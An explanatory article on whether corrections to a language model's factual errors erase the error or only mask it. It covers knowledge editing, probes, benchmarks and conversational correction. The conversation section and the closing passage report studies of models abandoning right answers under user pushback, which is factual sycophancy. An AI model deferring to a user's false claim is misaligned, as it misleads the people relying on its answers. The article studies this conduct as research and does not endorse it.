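# Whether correcting a language model's error removes the error or only changes what the model says

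## Stored facts, spoken answers and what a correction can change

A language model is a computer program that learns from a large body of writing how to continue text. Some of what it states about the world is false. Users can correct such an error by giving the model the right answer in conversation, and developers can correct it by altering selected numbers inside the model or by training it further on text that contains the right answer.

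In an invented example, a model completes "The capital of Australia is" with "Sydney". Someone corrects it, and on the next try the model produces "Canberra". A person who sees only the new answer cannot tell whether the correction erased the model's link between Australia's capital and Sydney or left it in place beneath something stronger. If the link remains, "Sydney" could return when the question is reworded, when a user objects, or after somebody trains the model on an unrelated task.

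### How a model arrives at an answer

A model's weights are the numbers, usually billions of them, that training adjusts and that stay fixed while the model is in use. Text enters as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. For every token that could come next the model computes a score, the logit, and a formula called the softmax turns the logits into probabilities that add up to one:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

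Here $z_i$ is the logit of token $i$. The probabilities depend only on the differences between logits. With only two candidate tokens, a logit lead of 4 is enough to give the higher one a probability of 98%.

The models at issue are transformers, which consist of many layers of the same design. Each token has a vector, a long list of numbers, that passes up through the layers. A layer does not replace the vector but adds to it, and this running sum is the residual stream. Leaving out some details, one layer does this:

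$$x_{\ell+1} = x_\ell + a_\ell + m_\ell$$

The term $a_\ell$ is the output of attention, which brings in information from other tokens. The term $m_\ell$ is the output of the MLP (multi-layer perceptron), a small network that works on each token's vector separately. In the Australia prompt, attention brings what earlier layers computed at "capital" and "Australia" into the vector at the last word, "is". After the top layer, a matrix converts the vector at "is" into logits.

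A correction in conversation doesn't change the model's weights. It adds tokens that the model can attend to only while they remain in the text it is processing. Fine-tuning trains an already trained model further on a smaller set of texts, adjusting its weights in many small steps to make those texts more probable. Knowledge editing also changes weights, but it is meant to change one chosen fact without affecting others.

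### Where a fact might sit

Researchers usually write a fact as a triple $(s, r, o)$ of subject, relation and object, such as (Australia, capital, Canberra). Hase, Hofweber and colleagues (2024) use this notation in *Fundamental Problems With Model Editing* and point out that, in practice, an edit only changes the output for one prompt from an old object to a new one. The change may not carry over to other prompts, so it helps to distinguish expressed answers from stored associations. An expressed answer is what the model outputs for a given prompt, while a stored association is a link between subject, relation and object that the weights make available across many prompts.

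One influential view holds that a language model stores associations in specific places. *What does the Knowledge Neuron Thesis Have to do with Knowledge?* (Niu, Liu and colleagues, 2024) traces the history of this view and then disputes it. In 2021, Geva and colleagues proposed that an MLP works as an associative memory. Its first half holds "keys", each of which responds to some pattern in the input, and its second half holds "values", which push the output towards particular tokens. In 2022, Dai and colleagues claimed that a single fact is stored in a handful of MLP neurons. Meng and colleagues proposed the same year that an MLP in the middle layers recalls the fact and attention in higher layers copies it into the answer. If recall works this way, finding the right key and changing its value replaces the fact where it is stored.

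An MLP can store facts for a transformer to recall. *Fine-Tuning Dynamics of In-Context Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) gives a construction that returns the right answer for every stored subject and relation, with a width proportional to the number of subjects times the number of possible answers. In *Constructing Efficient Fact-Storing MLPs for Transformers* (2025), researchers built an MLP that held a set of facts, trained a one-layer transformer around it, then replaced the MLP with one that held different facts. With a large enough MLP, the transformer gave the new facts with 99% accuracy, so its answers depended on the facts stored in the MLP. But the conditions reported as sufficient for this include removing the residual connections, which ordinary transformers have. The experiment also doesn't establish whether training by itself produces MLPs that work this way.

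Ravfogel, Yehudai and colleagues (2026) got a nearly opposite result in *Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers*. In contrast to the previous experiment, they let the network learn the subjects' vectors too, training one-layer transformers on random facts about 4,096 subjects. Each subject's vector came to contain the sum of all that subject's answers, and the MLP only selected the one that matched the relation. To check this, they froze the MLP and rewrote the subject vectors to encode new random facts. Much of the time, the frozen MLP returned the new answers. In a network like that, editing the MLP would change how the model selects an answer but leave every stored answer in place. It is uncertain how closely either toy network resembles a large model.

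Evidence from full-sized models casts doubt on the idea that a fact is stored in a single location. In *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026) studied Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3 8B, two open models with about eight billion weights each, on 2,000 prompts per model. One prompt was "The mother tongue of Angela Merkel is", which the model completes with "German". They also ran it with Bill Gates as the subject, which yields "English". Then they let only some layers process Merkel's name and fed the layers in between with activations from the Gates run. If the model still answered "German", it could do without the bypassed layers. They skipped as many layers as possible at each step and ended with a set in which every layer was needed.

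These sets nearly always contained several layers, often with gaps between them. On average, the models had finished processing the subject's name by about layer 5 of 32 in Llama and layer 8 of 36 in Qwen. When the search could end at a later layer, it found a different sufficient set for 80.1% of the facts in Llama and 82.7% in Qwen. These alternative sets were longer and ended much deeper, around layers 14 and 18 respectively. Hochman and colleagues therefore call the view that facts sit in specific MLP layers "simplistic and misleading".

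The alternative set only had to differ from the main one, so the two can share layers, and changing a shared layer could affect both. Hochman and colleagues also say they do not know whether a model uses the deeper routes when nothing interferes with it; the routes may be leftovers of training. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) reports that in a name-copying task, when experimenters removed the attention heads (the parallel units inside an attention layer) that normally write the answer, a known group of backup heads contributed more. That task involves no stored facts, so the result makes a similar shift to backup components plausible in factual recall but does not show that it happens.

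Even in a single ordinary run, a model can draw on several sources. In *Summing Up the Facts*, Chughtai, Cooney and Nanda (2024) analyzed how Pythia-2.8b, an older open model, produces its answers. Given "The Colosseum is in the country of", some attention heads raised the logits of things connected with the Colosseum, such as Italy and Rome. Other heads, along with the MLPs, raised the logits of countries in general. The model answered "Italy" because both groups raised its logit. Most of these contributions could not have produced the answer alone. Some contributions were also irrelevant to the question. For example, a head that extracts sports still raised the logit of "basketball" when the prompt asked for Michael Jordan's country.

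Changing one layer is often enough to alter a model's answer, which is puzzling if the model can reach the fact by several routes. Hochman and colleagues suggest that such an edit interferes with a step that retrieval has to pass through, wherever the fact is stored. Holmov, Youssef and colleagues (2026) offer a different explanation in *One Mask to Rule Them All*, which examines ROME and MEMIT, two methods that compute a small change to selected MLP weights. They argue that the original fact is still in the model, but the edited layer emits such a strong signal that attention in later layers gives it more weight than the original fact.

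### The case against discrete facts

Some researchers doubt that there is a stored fact to replace. Niu and colleagues took the method that had located facts in a few neurons and applied it to grammar. In BERT, a language model from 2018, they traced the difference between singular "this" or "that" and plural "these" or "those" to two neurons. Since the method also locates grammatical patterns, which are not facts about the world, its results are weak evidence that the neurons it finds hold knowledge. Niu and colleagues conclude that MLPs store "token expression patterns", regularities in which words follow which. *Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* (2025) raises the related worry that editing methods search for the smallest change that produces the target output, and so may find a shortcut that has little to do with the meaning of the fact.

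Hase and colleagues ask what kind of thing is being corrected. A model might resemble an agent with one set of beliefs, a database that holds whatever its makers put in, consistent or not, or a simulator of the many people who wrote its training text. Some of those people thought Sydney was Australia's capital, so a simulator would need both the wrong answer and the right one to continue different people's writing well. An edit that contains only a prompt and a new answer does not specify whose view to change. Training that rewards truthful and consistent answers pushes a model towards a single view, but Hase and colleagues say nobody knows how far.

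In *Emptying the Ocean with a Spoon*, Pinter and Elhadad (2023) argue that developers should not rely on direct editing as a systematic fix for factual errors, partly because it encourages people to trust models for facts. They prefer alternatives such as systems that look facts up in an outside source.

These objections are strong against the idea that a model keeps each fact in one place, like a filing cabinet. They are weaker against the question about Sydney, because a stored association, as defined above, doesn't need a single location. The weights only have to make the link available across many prompts, by any number of routes, and experiments can test whether they do. Similarly, "belief", a common word in this literature, refers here to a pattern in a model's behavior and internal representations, and implies nothing about whether the model experiences anything.

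### Overwriting, suppression and coexistence

After a correction, the old association can be overwritten, suppressed or left to coexist with the new one. If it is overwritten, no tested method can still retrieve it. If it is suppressed, it is still available, but the new answer outweighs it in ordinary use. If the two coexist, both answers are available in ordinary use, and the wording or setting determines which one the model gives.

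Removing an error and changing only what the model says can look alike, as an invented example shows. Suppose "Sydney" and "Canberra" are the only candidates, with logits of 6 and 2, so the model almost always says "Sydney". A patch adds 8 points to "Canberra" and leaves "Sydney" unchanged, so "Canberra" now leads by 10 to 6. Some contexts, perhaps those with unusual wording, cancel 6 of the patch's 8 points, and "Sydney" then leads again by 6 to 4. A different correction could change the stored values themselves, to 1 for "Sydney" and 6 for "Canberra", so that "Canberra" leads without a patch.

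| Invented case | Logit of "Sydney" | Logit of "Canberra" | Probability of "Canberra" |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the correction | 6 | 2 | 1.8% |
| With the patch | 6 | 10 | 98.2% |
| With the patch, in a context that cancels 6 of its 8 points | 6 | 4 | 11.9% |
| With changed stored values, in either context | 1 | 6 | 99.3% |

In ordinary use the two corrections differ by about one percentage point, which no user would notice. In the awkward context, the correction that relies on a patch fails because the context cancels the patch, while the other stays at 99.3%. Real contexts can also shift the stored values, so the difference is less clear there.

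Coexistence can produce the same probability as a failing patch. If both cities had a stored logit of 6, a context that favoured "Sydney" by 2 points would also leave "Canberra" at 11.9%. A single return of the old answer therefore shows that overwriting did not happen or was incomplete, but not whether the two answers coexist or the correction suppressed the old one. If everyday rewordings bring "Sydney" back, the answers coexist. If "Sydney" returns only when something weakens the correction, such as sustained pressure or further training, the correction suppressed it.

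To test whether a correction has overwritten an error, we can compare the error with other wrong answers. If it has been overwritten, "Sydney" should be no easier to elicit than, say, "Melbourne". A difference between them would not be conclusive, though, because Sydney is larger and better known, and a model that had never stored the error might still guess it.

Failing to find the old answer is also only weak evidence that a correction removed it. *Repeated Shared Access Enables Grokking* (2026) describes small models in which one part stores facts and another selects which piece of that memory to use. Zeroing either part reduced recall to almost nothing, so recall alone could not distinguish lost facts from lost access to them. Direct questions also revealed little of any milder damage. After the experimenters deleted a quarter of the memory's parameters, the models still recalled 99.7%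 of single facts, but their accuracy on unfamiliar questions that chain two facts fell from 81% to 52%.

Hase and colleagues note that almost all evaluations of editing turn a true answer into a false one, because true answers are easy to find. Holmov and colleagues, for instance, illustrate their work with an edit that changes a model's answer about which element Marie Curie discovered from radium to krypton. They reversed most such edits by deleting a small, shared subset of the edited weights, which restored the true answers. A true fact probably has more support elsewhere in a model than an error does, so its survival under a false edit does not show that an error would survive a true correction equally well. Hase and colleagues also cite earlier work in which inserting falsehoods was easier than correcting mistakes.

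Researchers can look for the old answer inside the model as well as in its output. The logit lens takes the residual stream at an intermediate layer and applies the matrix that normally converts the final vector into logits. The result shows which tokens score highest at that layer, so "Sydney" might rank highly halfway through the model even though the model outputs "Canberra".

A linear probe is a simple classifier or linear map that researchers fit to a model's internal vectors to test whether the vectors contain some piece of information. Ravfogel and colleagues fitted such maps to the subject vectors of five pretrained models and could often recover the right answer, with the best results at a point between half and four-fifths of the way up the model. They call this evidence correlational because a successful probe shows that the information is present, but not that the model uses it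 to answer.

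## Finding out what kind of error it is before correcting it

A wrong answer can have several causes. The model may have stored a false association, perhaps because its training text often repeated a mistake. It may have nothing stored and be guessing. Or it may have the right answer in its weights but state a different one. A single wrong answer doesn't show which of these is the cause, and each needs a different correction, so it is worth finding the cause first. Five tests that take little effort help identify it.

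### Five tests to run first

The first step is to ask the model the same question repeatedly. Models usually pick each token at random according to its probability, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly they favour the most likely tokens. At temperature 1, the model uses its probabilities unchanged. In *LLMs Know More Than They Show*, Orgad, Toker and colleagues (2024) sampled 30 answers per question at this setting and sorted the errors by pattern. They called an error consistent if the same wrong answer made up at least half the sample. They called right and wrong answers "competing" if each came up at least five times and their counts differed by five or less. Another class was for questions with more than ten different answers. The full scheme covered 96% of the trivia errors of Mistral-7B-Instruct, an open model with seven billion weights.

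If a model gives different answers when asked the same question repeatedly, it is probably guessing, but it can also give the same wrong answer every time without having stored it. For example, a model with no information about an obscure novelist with a Portuguese name might always say she was born in Lisbon. We can check by asking where invented novelists with similar names were born. If the model says "Lisbon" for them too, its answer comes from a general pattern rather than anything it has stored about the real novelist.

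The next step is to reword the question, reverse it ("Which country has Sydney as its capital?") and negate it, and then to ask it in a fresh chat, because an earlier remark in a conversation can cause an error that has no basis in the weights. *Not One Belief* (2026) found that, in one open model, errors that persist when the same question is repeated usually persist through these changes too.

The fourth test compares the probabilities of the right and wrong answers. The probability of an answer $a$ to a question $q$ is the product of the probabilities of its tokens, each given the ones before it:

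$$P(a \mid q) = \prod_{i=1}^{n} P(a_i \mid q, a_{<i})$$

Multiplying token probabilities tends to give longer answers lower scores, so per-token averages are a fairer comparison when answers differ in length. If "Sydney" has a probability of 0.70 and nothing else exceeds 0.02, the model strongly favors one wrong answer. If "Sydney" has 0.12, "Canberra" 0.09 and a dozen other cities slightly less, the model is probably guessing. When a provider doesn't reveal probabilities, the frequency of each answer in a large sample is a rough substitute.

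The last step is to ask several questions whose answers depend on the fact, such as where Australia's parliament meets, because the model may have memorized the answer to any one of them separately.

| Test | Stored false association | Gap filled by guessing | Right answer held but not stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Repeat the question | The same wrong answer dominates | Answers scatter, or follow a stereotype | A wrong answer dominates; the right one appears rarely or never |
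| Reword it | The wrong answer persists | The answer often changes | Some wordings bring out the right answer |
| Use a fresh chat | The wrong answer persists | The answer may change | The wrong answer usually persists |
| Compare probabilities | The wrong answer leads clearly | No answer leads clearly, unless a stereotype does | The right answer may score well only when the model is asked to judge it |
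| Ask dependent questions | Answers fit the wrong fact | Answers do not fit together | Answers often fit the right fact |

An error can fit more than one column. A model may have stored both "Sydney" and "Canberra", in which case it has both a false association and a right answer it doesn't express. Unless someone checks the training text, calling an error "stored" is an inference from the model's behavior. *LUMOS* (2026) points out that studies of model knowledge rarely make this check.

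A model's internal activations help least in identifying consistent errors, which most resemble knowledge. Orgad and colleagues trained probes to recognize each error pattern from these activations and scored the probes by AUC, the chance that a probe ranks a random example of the pattern above a random example of anything else (0.5 is chance level). The probes scored 0.84 to 0.90 for questions with many different answers, but only 0.59 to 0.67 for consistent errors. *Masked by Consensus* (2026) cites a related finding that when a model retrieves incorrect knowledge, its internal states look just like those behind correct answers.

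### Right answers that the model does not state

In 2024, Orgad and colleagues tested whether a model's activations could be used to pick out the right answer when the model usually gave a wrong one. They trained a linear probe to predict whether an answer was correct from the activations at the answer's tokens. On trivia questions the probe reached an AUC of 0.85 for Mistral-7B-Instruct, while the best measure that used only output probabilities reached 0.75. They then used the probe to choose among the model's 30 sampled answers. Accuracy rose by as much as 30 to 40 percentage points for some kinds of error, including questions that the model mostly got wrong, but barely rose where the model was already mostly right.

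This probe could choose only from answers the model had produced. When transferred to a different type of task, it also rarely did better than the output probabilities.

A probe that recognizes a doubtful answer need not have access to the right one. Gekhman, Ben David and colleagues (2025), in *Inside-Out*, therefore defined knowledge as the ability to rank right answers above wrong ones for the same question:

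$$K = \frac{\text{right–wrong pairs in which the right answer scores higher}}{\text{all right–wrong pairs}}$$

The score can come from the model's outputs or from its internal activations. They say a model has "hidden knowledge" if some internal score gives a higher average $K$ than every output-based score. They tested three open models with seven to nine billion weights on about 1,700 questions about spouses, manufacturers, record labels and authors. For each question, they sampled 1,000 answers, had another language model mark them, and added the right answer if it had not come up. They compared one internal score, a linear probe, with three output-based scores: the probability that the model produces the answer, that probability adjusted for length, and the probability that the model says "True" when asked whether the answer is correct.

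One question was which company makes the Volvo B58, a bus whose name resembles that of a BMW engine. Gemma 2 9B gave "BMW" a probability of 0.761, "Volvo" 0.012 and "Volvo Buses" almost nothing. Two candidate answers were right and four were wrong, which makes eight pairs of one right and one wrong answer. The model's probabilities of producing each answer ranked only three pairs correctly ($K = 0.375$). When the model judged proposed answers, it gave "Volvo Buses" and "BMW Group" the same score, 0.980, and ranked five pairs correctly. The probe ranked all eight correctly.

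Averaged over all models and questions, the probe's $K$ was 40% higher in relative terms than the best output-based score. The gap ranged from 14% for Llama to 57% for Gemma. In 9% of questions, the probe ranked the right answer above every wrong one even though the model never produced it in 1,000 attempts. Someone relying on sampling alone would conclude that the model lacks these facts. However, Gekhman and colleagues did not test related facts, and they used only one wording per question, so the model might have produced some of the missing answers if asked differently.

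Knowledge that seems hidden inside a model may already be detectable in its output logits, as a later experiment found. In *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026) asked a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, whether 1,200 conclusions followed from their premises. Half did, but the model answered "YES" every time. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with an AUC of 0.96, but the difference between the model's own "YES" and "NO" logits already separated them with an AUC of 0.89. The model was so biased towards "YES" that this difference never fell below zero. Changing only the cut-off raised accuracy from 50% to 81%. In an 8B model of the same family, the probe's advantage over the logits shrank to 0.008.

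A constant bias of this kind can't fully explain the results of Gekhman and colleagues, because adding the same amount to every answer's score leaves the ranking unchanged. Villuri and colleagues also found that when models wrote their own answers, ten features of the visible text predicted correctness at least as well as probes did. This is more troubling for Gekhman and colleagues' results, because some of what probes detect may be what right answers tend to look like. Villuri and colleagues used a logic task, though, so their finding doesn't show how much of what probes detect in factual recall is the look of the answer.

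Researchers can also look for unexpressed answers without examining a model's internals. *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?* (Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues, 2026) counted a fact as encoded if a model could supply it when given the original Wikipedia passage up to the missing words, or the same passage ending in a question. It counted the fact as known only if the model also answered four separate questions, two of them reversed, correctly more than half the time. GPT-5 and Gemini 3 had encoded 95–98% of the 2,150 facts but could not recall 25–33% without intermediate reasoning. Across the models tested, reasoning before answering recovered 40–65% of the facts that were encoded but not directly known.

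This suggests trying two more prompts before correcting an error. One recreates the setting in which the fact probably appeared in training, and the other lets the model reason before answering. If either produces "Canberra", the correction needs to make that answer easier to retrieve rather than teach it, and may also have to deal with a competing "Sydney".

### HalluEditBench and the correction of real errors

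For years, the standard tests of knowledge editing, which is meant to fix a model's errors, did not check whether the model was wrong before the edit. In *Can Knowledge Editing Really Correct Hallucinations?*, Huang, Chen and colleagues (2024) tested Llama 2 7B on three common datasets before making any edits. It already answered 47%, 37% and 61% of the questions correctly. After edits with ROME, it scored 96–97%, but those scores included many questions that had needed no correction.

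Huang and colleagues' own benchmark, HalluEditBench, starts from verified errors. They took 143,557 facts from the public database Wikidata, covering 26 topics, and discarded questions with more than one right answer. They asked Llama 2 7B, Llama 3 8B and Mistral 7B v0.3 the remaining questions and kept the ones each model got wrong, between 12,619 and 14,366 per model. The benchmark uses about 2,000 of these for each model.

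They tested ROME, MEMIT and five other methods. FT-L and FT-M fine-tune a single layer, while LoRA trains small matrices added to the model. GRACE leaves the original weights alone and uses a lookup table of corrections to adjust the model's activations. ICE puts the right fact in the prompt.

| Property | What the questions tested | Results |
|---|---|---|
| Efficacy | The original question | GRACE did best, followed by ICE, LoRA, ROME, MEMIT, FT-M and FT-L |
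| Generalization | Reworded, yes-or-no, multiple-choice and reversed questions | Only ICE brought more than a slight gain; GRACE did worse than no edit |
| Portability | Chains of up to six facts | ICE gained marginally at best; the others mostly did worse than no edit |
| Locality | Whether answers on other facts about the subject stayed the same | Below 40% on Llama 3 and Mistral for all but FT-M and ICE |
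| Robustness | Up to ten rounds of objections | All fell sharply on Llama 2; ROME and MEMIT held up on the other two models; ICE and GRACE were weak |

FT-M, which had scored almost 100% on the older datasets, corrected only about 60% of the errors in Llama 2 and Mistral. Before any editing, the models also got some reworded and multi-step questions right, although they had failed every original question. A generalization score after an edit therefore means little unless it is compared with the score before the edit.

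HalluEditBench shows that a model gave a wrong answer, but not why. Huang and colleagues ran the models at temperature 0, where the likeliest token always wins, so their results can't distinguish a stable false association from a guess that happened to be the likeliest of many. Most of the scores also count right answers without recording whether a wrong answer repeats the original error. The yes-or-no questions that name the old error come closest to testing whether it persists, but a "yes" may only reflect a tendency to agree, as with the model that agreed to all 1,200 conclusions.

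In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) applied six editing methods to questions that Llama 2 7B Chat had answered incorrectly. The edited models answered 38.5% correctly on average, compared with the roughly 96% reported in earlier studies. Among the methods, FT-M scored 61%, ROME 59%, MEMIT 55% and GRACE 1%.

Much of the difference came from scoring. Older tests gave the model the correct preceding tokens as it predicted each token of the answer, and cut off the output at the length of the correct answer. When Yang and colleagues let models write freely on ZsRE, an older dataset, average success fell from 96% to 44%. GRACE's score fell most because models edited with it often gave the right answer and then added something false. After 1,000 edits made one after another, average success across methods fell to about 10%.

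*Is Model Editing Built on Sand?* adds a test with negated questions. If an edit had changed the meaning of a fact, the model should stop giving the new answer when the question is negated. Edited models kept giving the new answer, and every method scored badly once these failures were counted.

### The direction problem

Even well-scored editing experiments usually replace a true answer with a false one, which is the opposite of a correction. CounterFact, the dataset introduced with ROME in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT* (2022), consists of false statements chosen because the model gives them low scores before editing. In an example from *Detecting Edit Failures In Large Language Models* (2023), the edit makes English the mother tongue of the French actress Danielle Darrieux. An edit counts as effective when the false answer becomes more probable than the true one. A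 model that gives "English" a probability of 0.31 and "French" 0.30 therefore passes, even though the true answer is still almost as probable as the false one.

If "French" comes back later, a truth has survived a false edit. That truth had support from related facts, because Darrieux was born in France, grew up there and made most of her films in French. A real error, such as a mistaken birth year, may have no such support, and after a correction the model's other knowledge would favour the right answer. *Long-form evaluation of model editing* (2024) offers modest evidence for this. When edited models wrote longer texts, they generally kept to the new fact better if the edit had corrected an error. The same evaluation classed only 8% of CounterFact edits on one model and 18% on another as updates of an existing fact, so the models may never have held many of the truths that were supposedly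 overwritten.

But some errors do have support. Popular misconceptions appear in many texts, and many true sentences link "Sydney" with Australia. Other errors come from a habit, such as naming the largest city as the capital, and correcting the answer for one country leaves the habit in place. The argument from supporting knowledge is also weakest for obscure subjects, about which a model knows little else. Calderon and colleagues found that recall was often more than 25 percentage points worse for rare facts than for popular ones. Earlier work cited by Hase and colleagues, which found falsehoods easier to insert than mistakes to correct, is also evidence against that argument. A fact's plausibility may matter too, whether the change corrects an error or inserts one.

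Nishi, Ramesh and colleagues (2024), in *Representation Shattering in Transformers*, made both kinds of edit in the same network. They trained a two-layer transformer on artificial facts about 2,048 entities arranged in rings, then edited it with ROME. When they corrected facts that the network had learned wrongly, its accuracy on facts the edit was meant to preserve fell by about 23 percentage points. When they replaced a true answer with its immediate neighbour on the ring, that accuracy fell by 2 points, and when they replaced it with an entity two steps away, it fell by 67. The size of the change clearly mattered, but these figures measure damage to other facts, not whether the old answer survived.

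Results from false edits probably overstate how well an isolated error would survive a correction, but there is no good reason to assume they do so for a widespread misconception or an error produced by a habit.

### Matched controls and what to record

A matched control tests the direction problem using two copies of the model. One is trained on documents that say Canberra is Australia's capital. The other is trained on the same documents, with the same settings and number of steps, but with "Sydney" in place of "Canberra" wherever they name the capital. Any difference between the copies then comes from which city the documents name as the capital. Comparing both with a third copy that gets neither training shows what the training changed in each.

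If the model originally said "Sydney", training corrected the first copy and reinforced the error in the second. To compare how well true and false answers persist, we also need to take facts the original model got right and train false versions over them in the same way. Suppose that, under identical questioning, the old answer returns in 20% of trials after false edits and in 5% after corrections. Then true answers were more persistent than false ones in this model, provided the two sets of facts were about equally well known and the model favored its original answers to both about equally strongly. Each comparison needs several runs because training involves chance.

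To see what a correction changed, testers should run the same prompts before and after it, under the same conditions. Before the correction, they should save the exact model version, prompts, sampling settings and complete answers, not just the first few words. For each prompt, they should count the old answer, the right answer and other wrong answers separately, and record the probabilities of the first two where possible. If "Sydney" falls from 90% to 10% when the model is asked for Australia's capital, testers can then see whether "Canberra" replaced it or another wrong answer, such as "Melbourne", did. The prompts should include rewordings, negations, questions that depend on the corrected fact and questions about unrelated facts, and some should play no part in the correction.

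### How many trials are enough

Suppose the corrected model answers 60 questions and "Sydney" never returns. If the true reversion rate is $p$ and the trials are independent, the chance of seeing no reversions is $(1-p)^{60}$. The highest rate still compatible with this result at 95% confidence is the one that makes the chance equal to 5%:

$$(1-p)^{60} = 0.05 \quad\Rightarrow\quad p = 1 - 0.05^{1/60} \approx 0.049$$

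A test with no reversions in 60 trials is consistent with a true reversion rate of up to 4.9%. A model that reverted 2% of the time would pass such a test 30% of the time. Dividing 3 by the number of trials approximates the upper limit, and getting that limit below 1% takes 299 trials without a reversion.

Independence between trials is the difficult condition to meet. Asking one question 60 times at temperature 0 amounts to a single trial. Ten samples from each of six wordings may be worth little more than six trials if each wording nearly always gets the same answer, and six trials without the error are still compatible with an error rate of up to 39%. Villuri and colleagues dealt with a similar problem by computing their margins of error over whole groups of related questions. The limit also applies only to the kind of question in the sample, so 60 polite, direct questions can't show how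 often the model returns to "Sydney" when a user argues.

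## Correcting the model in conversation or through added text

A user's message changes the context but not the weights. If $\theta$ stands for the weights, $q$ for the question and $c$ for everything else in the context, the model draws its answer $a$ from the distribution

$$P(a \mid c, q; \theta)$$

A user who writes "No, the capital of Australia is Canberra" changes $c$ but not $\theta$. A new chat starts without that sentence, so "Sydney" is exactly as probable as it was before the correction. Some products have a memory feature that saves notes from earlier chats and adds them to later prompts. The correction then carries over as text, but only into chats where the software adds the note.

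A correction in conversation can at best suppress a stored association, not overwrite it, and only while the correcting text remains in the context. How well it suppresses the association depends on what the text contains.

### Which part of the message changes the answer

Users who tell a model it is wrong often supply a different answer at the same time. *Not One Belief* separates the objection from the supplied answer. In its main experiment, Qwen2.5-7B, an open model from 2024, answered 200 trivia questions, 119 of them correctly. Each conversation then continued in several versions that differed only in the user's second message.

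| Second message | Wrong answers that became right (of 81) | Right answers that became wrong (of 119) |
|---|---|---|
| Asks the model to answer again | 0 | 5 |
| Agrees with the model | 2 | 8 |
| Objects without offering another answer | 12 | 71 |
| States the right answer | 57 | 10 |
| Objects and states the right answer | 65 | 15 |
| States a wrong answer | 1 | 77 |
| Objects and states a wrong answer | 0 | 30 |

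Nearly all the repairs came from messages that contained the right answer. An objection that offered no alternative broke six times as many answers as it repaired, so users have little reason to trust the new answer when a model changes its answer after "I think that's wrong." Most of the right answers that seemed to break after the user stated the right answer were scoring errors. Results were similar across 27 everyday rewordings of the messages, with 2.6% of all questions going from wrong to right when the user named no answer and 27.5% when the user named the right one. Other models and datasets showed the same pattern. In every full-sized comparison that the analysis retained, an objection that stated the right answer repaired at least four times as many errors as asking again.

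The table also shows that a model's agreement may mean little. When the user only stated an answer, the model replaced 70% of its wrong answers with the right one, but it also abandoned 65% of its right answers when the user stated a wrong one. When the user also gave an objection, the figures were 80% and 25%, so the model did distinguish between good and bad corrections in that case. It is unclear why the objection made false suggestions less persuasive.

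### Errors that survive a second question

All 81 errors remained when the model was asked to answer again, and *Not One Belief* tests other ways to correct them. (They cover 80 distinct questions because one appears twice.) Repeating the request had corrected one error by the third turn, two by the fifth and three by the tenth. Asking in a fresh chat corrected none. Inviting the model to reply "ABSTAIN" if unsure also corrected none. The model abstained on 94% of these questions and answered the rest incorrectly, and it also abstained on 62% of the questions it had been getting right. Telling the model the right answer corrected between 75% and 95% of the errors, depending on the phrasing, and hedging that statement made little difference.

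The fresh-chat result is less informative than it looks, because at temperature 0 the same question should nearly always get the same answer. With random sampling, a new chat might sometimes produce the right answer, but that would not mean the earlier chat had corrected the model.

Two replications tested the claim on 230 further errors from Qwen2.5-7B, 160 from Llama-3-8B, 139 from Mistral-7B and 61 from Qwen2.5-32B. Under a criterion fixed before the models produced any answers, the claim would fail for a model if a message that named no answer repaired 15% or more of its persistent errors. No such message reached 15% under the planned scoring. The closest was an "I don't know" message, which repaired about 12% of errors in a later, larger run on Llama and the 32B model. It reached 15% for Llama (24 of 160) under an alternative scoring, but that scoring also counted nine of those 24 answers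 as right from the start. Stating the right answer repaired 89–94% of errors for the Qwen and Llama models. The figure for Mistral was 72%, but it fell to 55% once another model read the answers in full, because Mistral sometimes named the right answer while rejecting it.

These models all date from 2024, and none of the messages asked them to reason step by step. Reasoning often helped models recall facts in the tests by Calderon and colleagues, so asking these models to reason first might have corrected some of the "persistent" errors.

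A search system might supply the right answer when the user doesn't know it. To test this, *Not One Belief* uses BM25, a standard method that ranks texts by the words they share with a query, to pick one sentence from documents about each question. Across four models, the top-ranked sentence repaired 22–27% of persistent errors. The models gave the right answer in 90 of the 111 cases where that sentence contained it, and in 20 of the 330 where it did not. On questions the models had been answering correctly, sentences without the answer reduced accuracy from 100% to between 30% and 78%, depending on the model.

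Checking that retrieved text contains the answer before showing it to the model requires already knowing the answer. When a filter instead compared the retrieved text with the model's own answer, the system repaired only 2–12% of errors. Retrieval is therefore a good way to correct errors when a trusted source contains the fact, but it is risky if the search may return text that is on topic without containing the answer.

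### Confidence after a correction

If a correction changed what a model takes to be true, we might expect its confidence to change accordingly. *Not One Belief* compares four measures of confidence on the same conversations. The first is the confidence the model states in words. The second is the likelihood of its answer, averaged over tokens. The third, P(True), is the probability the model assigns to "true" when asked whether its answer is true or false. The fourth is a linear probe trained on the model's activations to predict whether its initial answers were right. The probe is left unchanged for the rest of the conversation.

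When the user asked Qwen2.5-7B to answer again, its stated confidence fell by 0.10 on average, while the likelihood rose by 0.14 and the probe's score by 0.15. P(True) hardly moved. The probe's score rose by 0.38 on answers that stayed wrong, and by 0.64 on answers that went from wrong to right after a correction. It fell when the model abandoned a right answer. So in this model, the probe tracked whichever answer the model kept, whether or not it was true.

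That finding holds for few models. When the probe was tested on questions outside its training data, the rise in its score on persistent errors remained in Qwen2.5-7B and, to a lesser extent, in Llama-3-8B, but not in Qwen2-7B, Qwen2.5-14B, Mistral-7B or Phi-4. The result is also a correlation, since nobody altered the activations to see whether the answer changed.

After a user had argued for a wrong answer, the probe and the likelihood became worse at separating right answers from wrong ones. The probe's AUC fell from 0.85 to 0.65 and the likelihood's from 0.85 to 0.63, while P(True) stayed at about 0.86. These figures come from one model, one dataset and one kind of message, but they are reason enough not to treat a more fluent or more probable answer as evidence that a correction has worked.

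### Learning or deference

A model that accepts a correction may be using new information or deferring to the user. Researchers call deference to a user's false beliefs factual sycophancy. They usually attribute it to training on human ratings, which rewards agreement because people tend to give higher ratings to answers that agree with them. Shapira, Cheng and Orgad (2026) offer a different explanation in *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* They argue that models revise their answers in response to any relevant claim in the context, and that sycophancy occurs when they give a user's unsupported claim too much weight.

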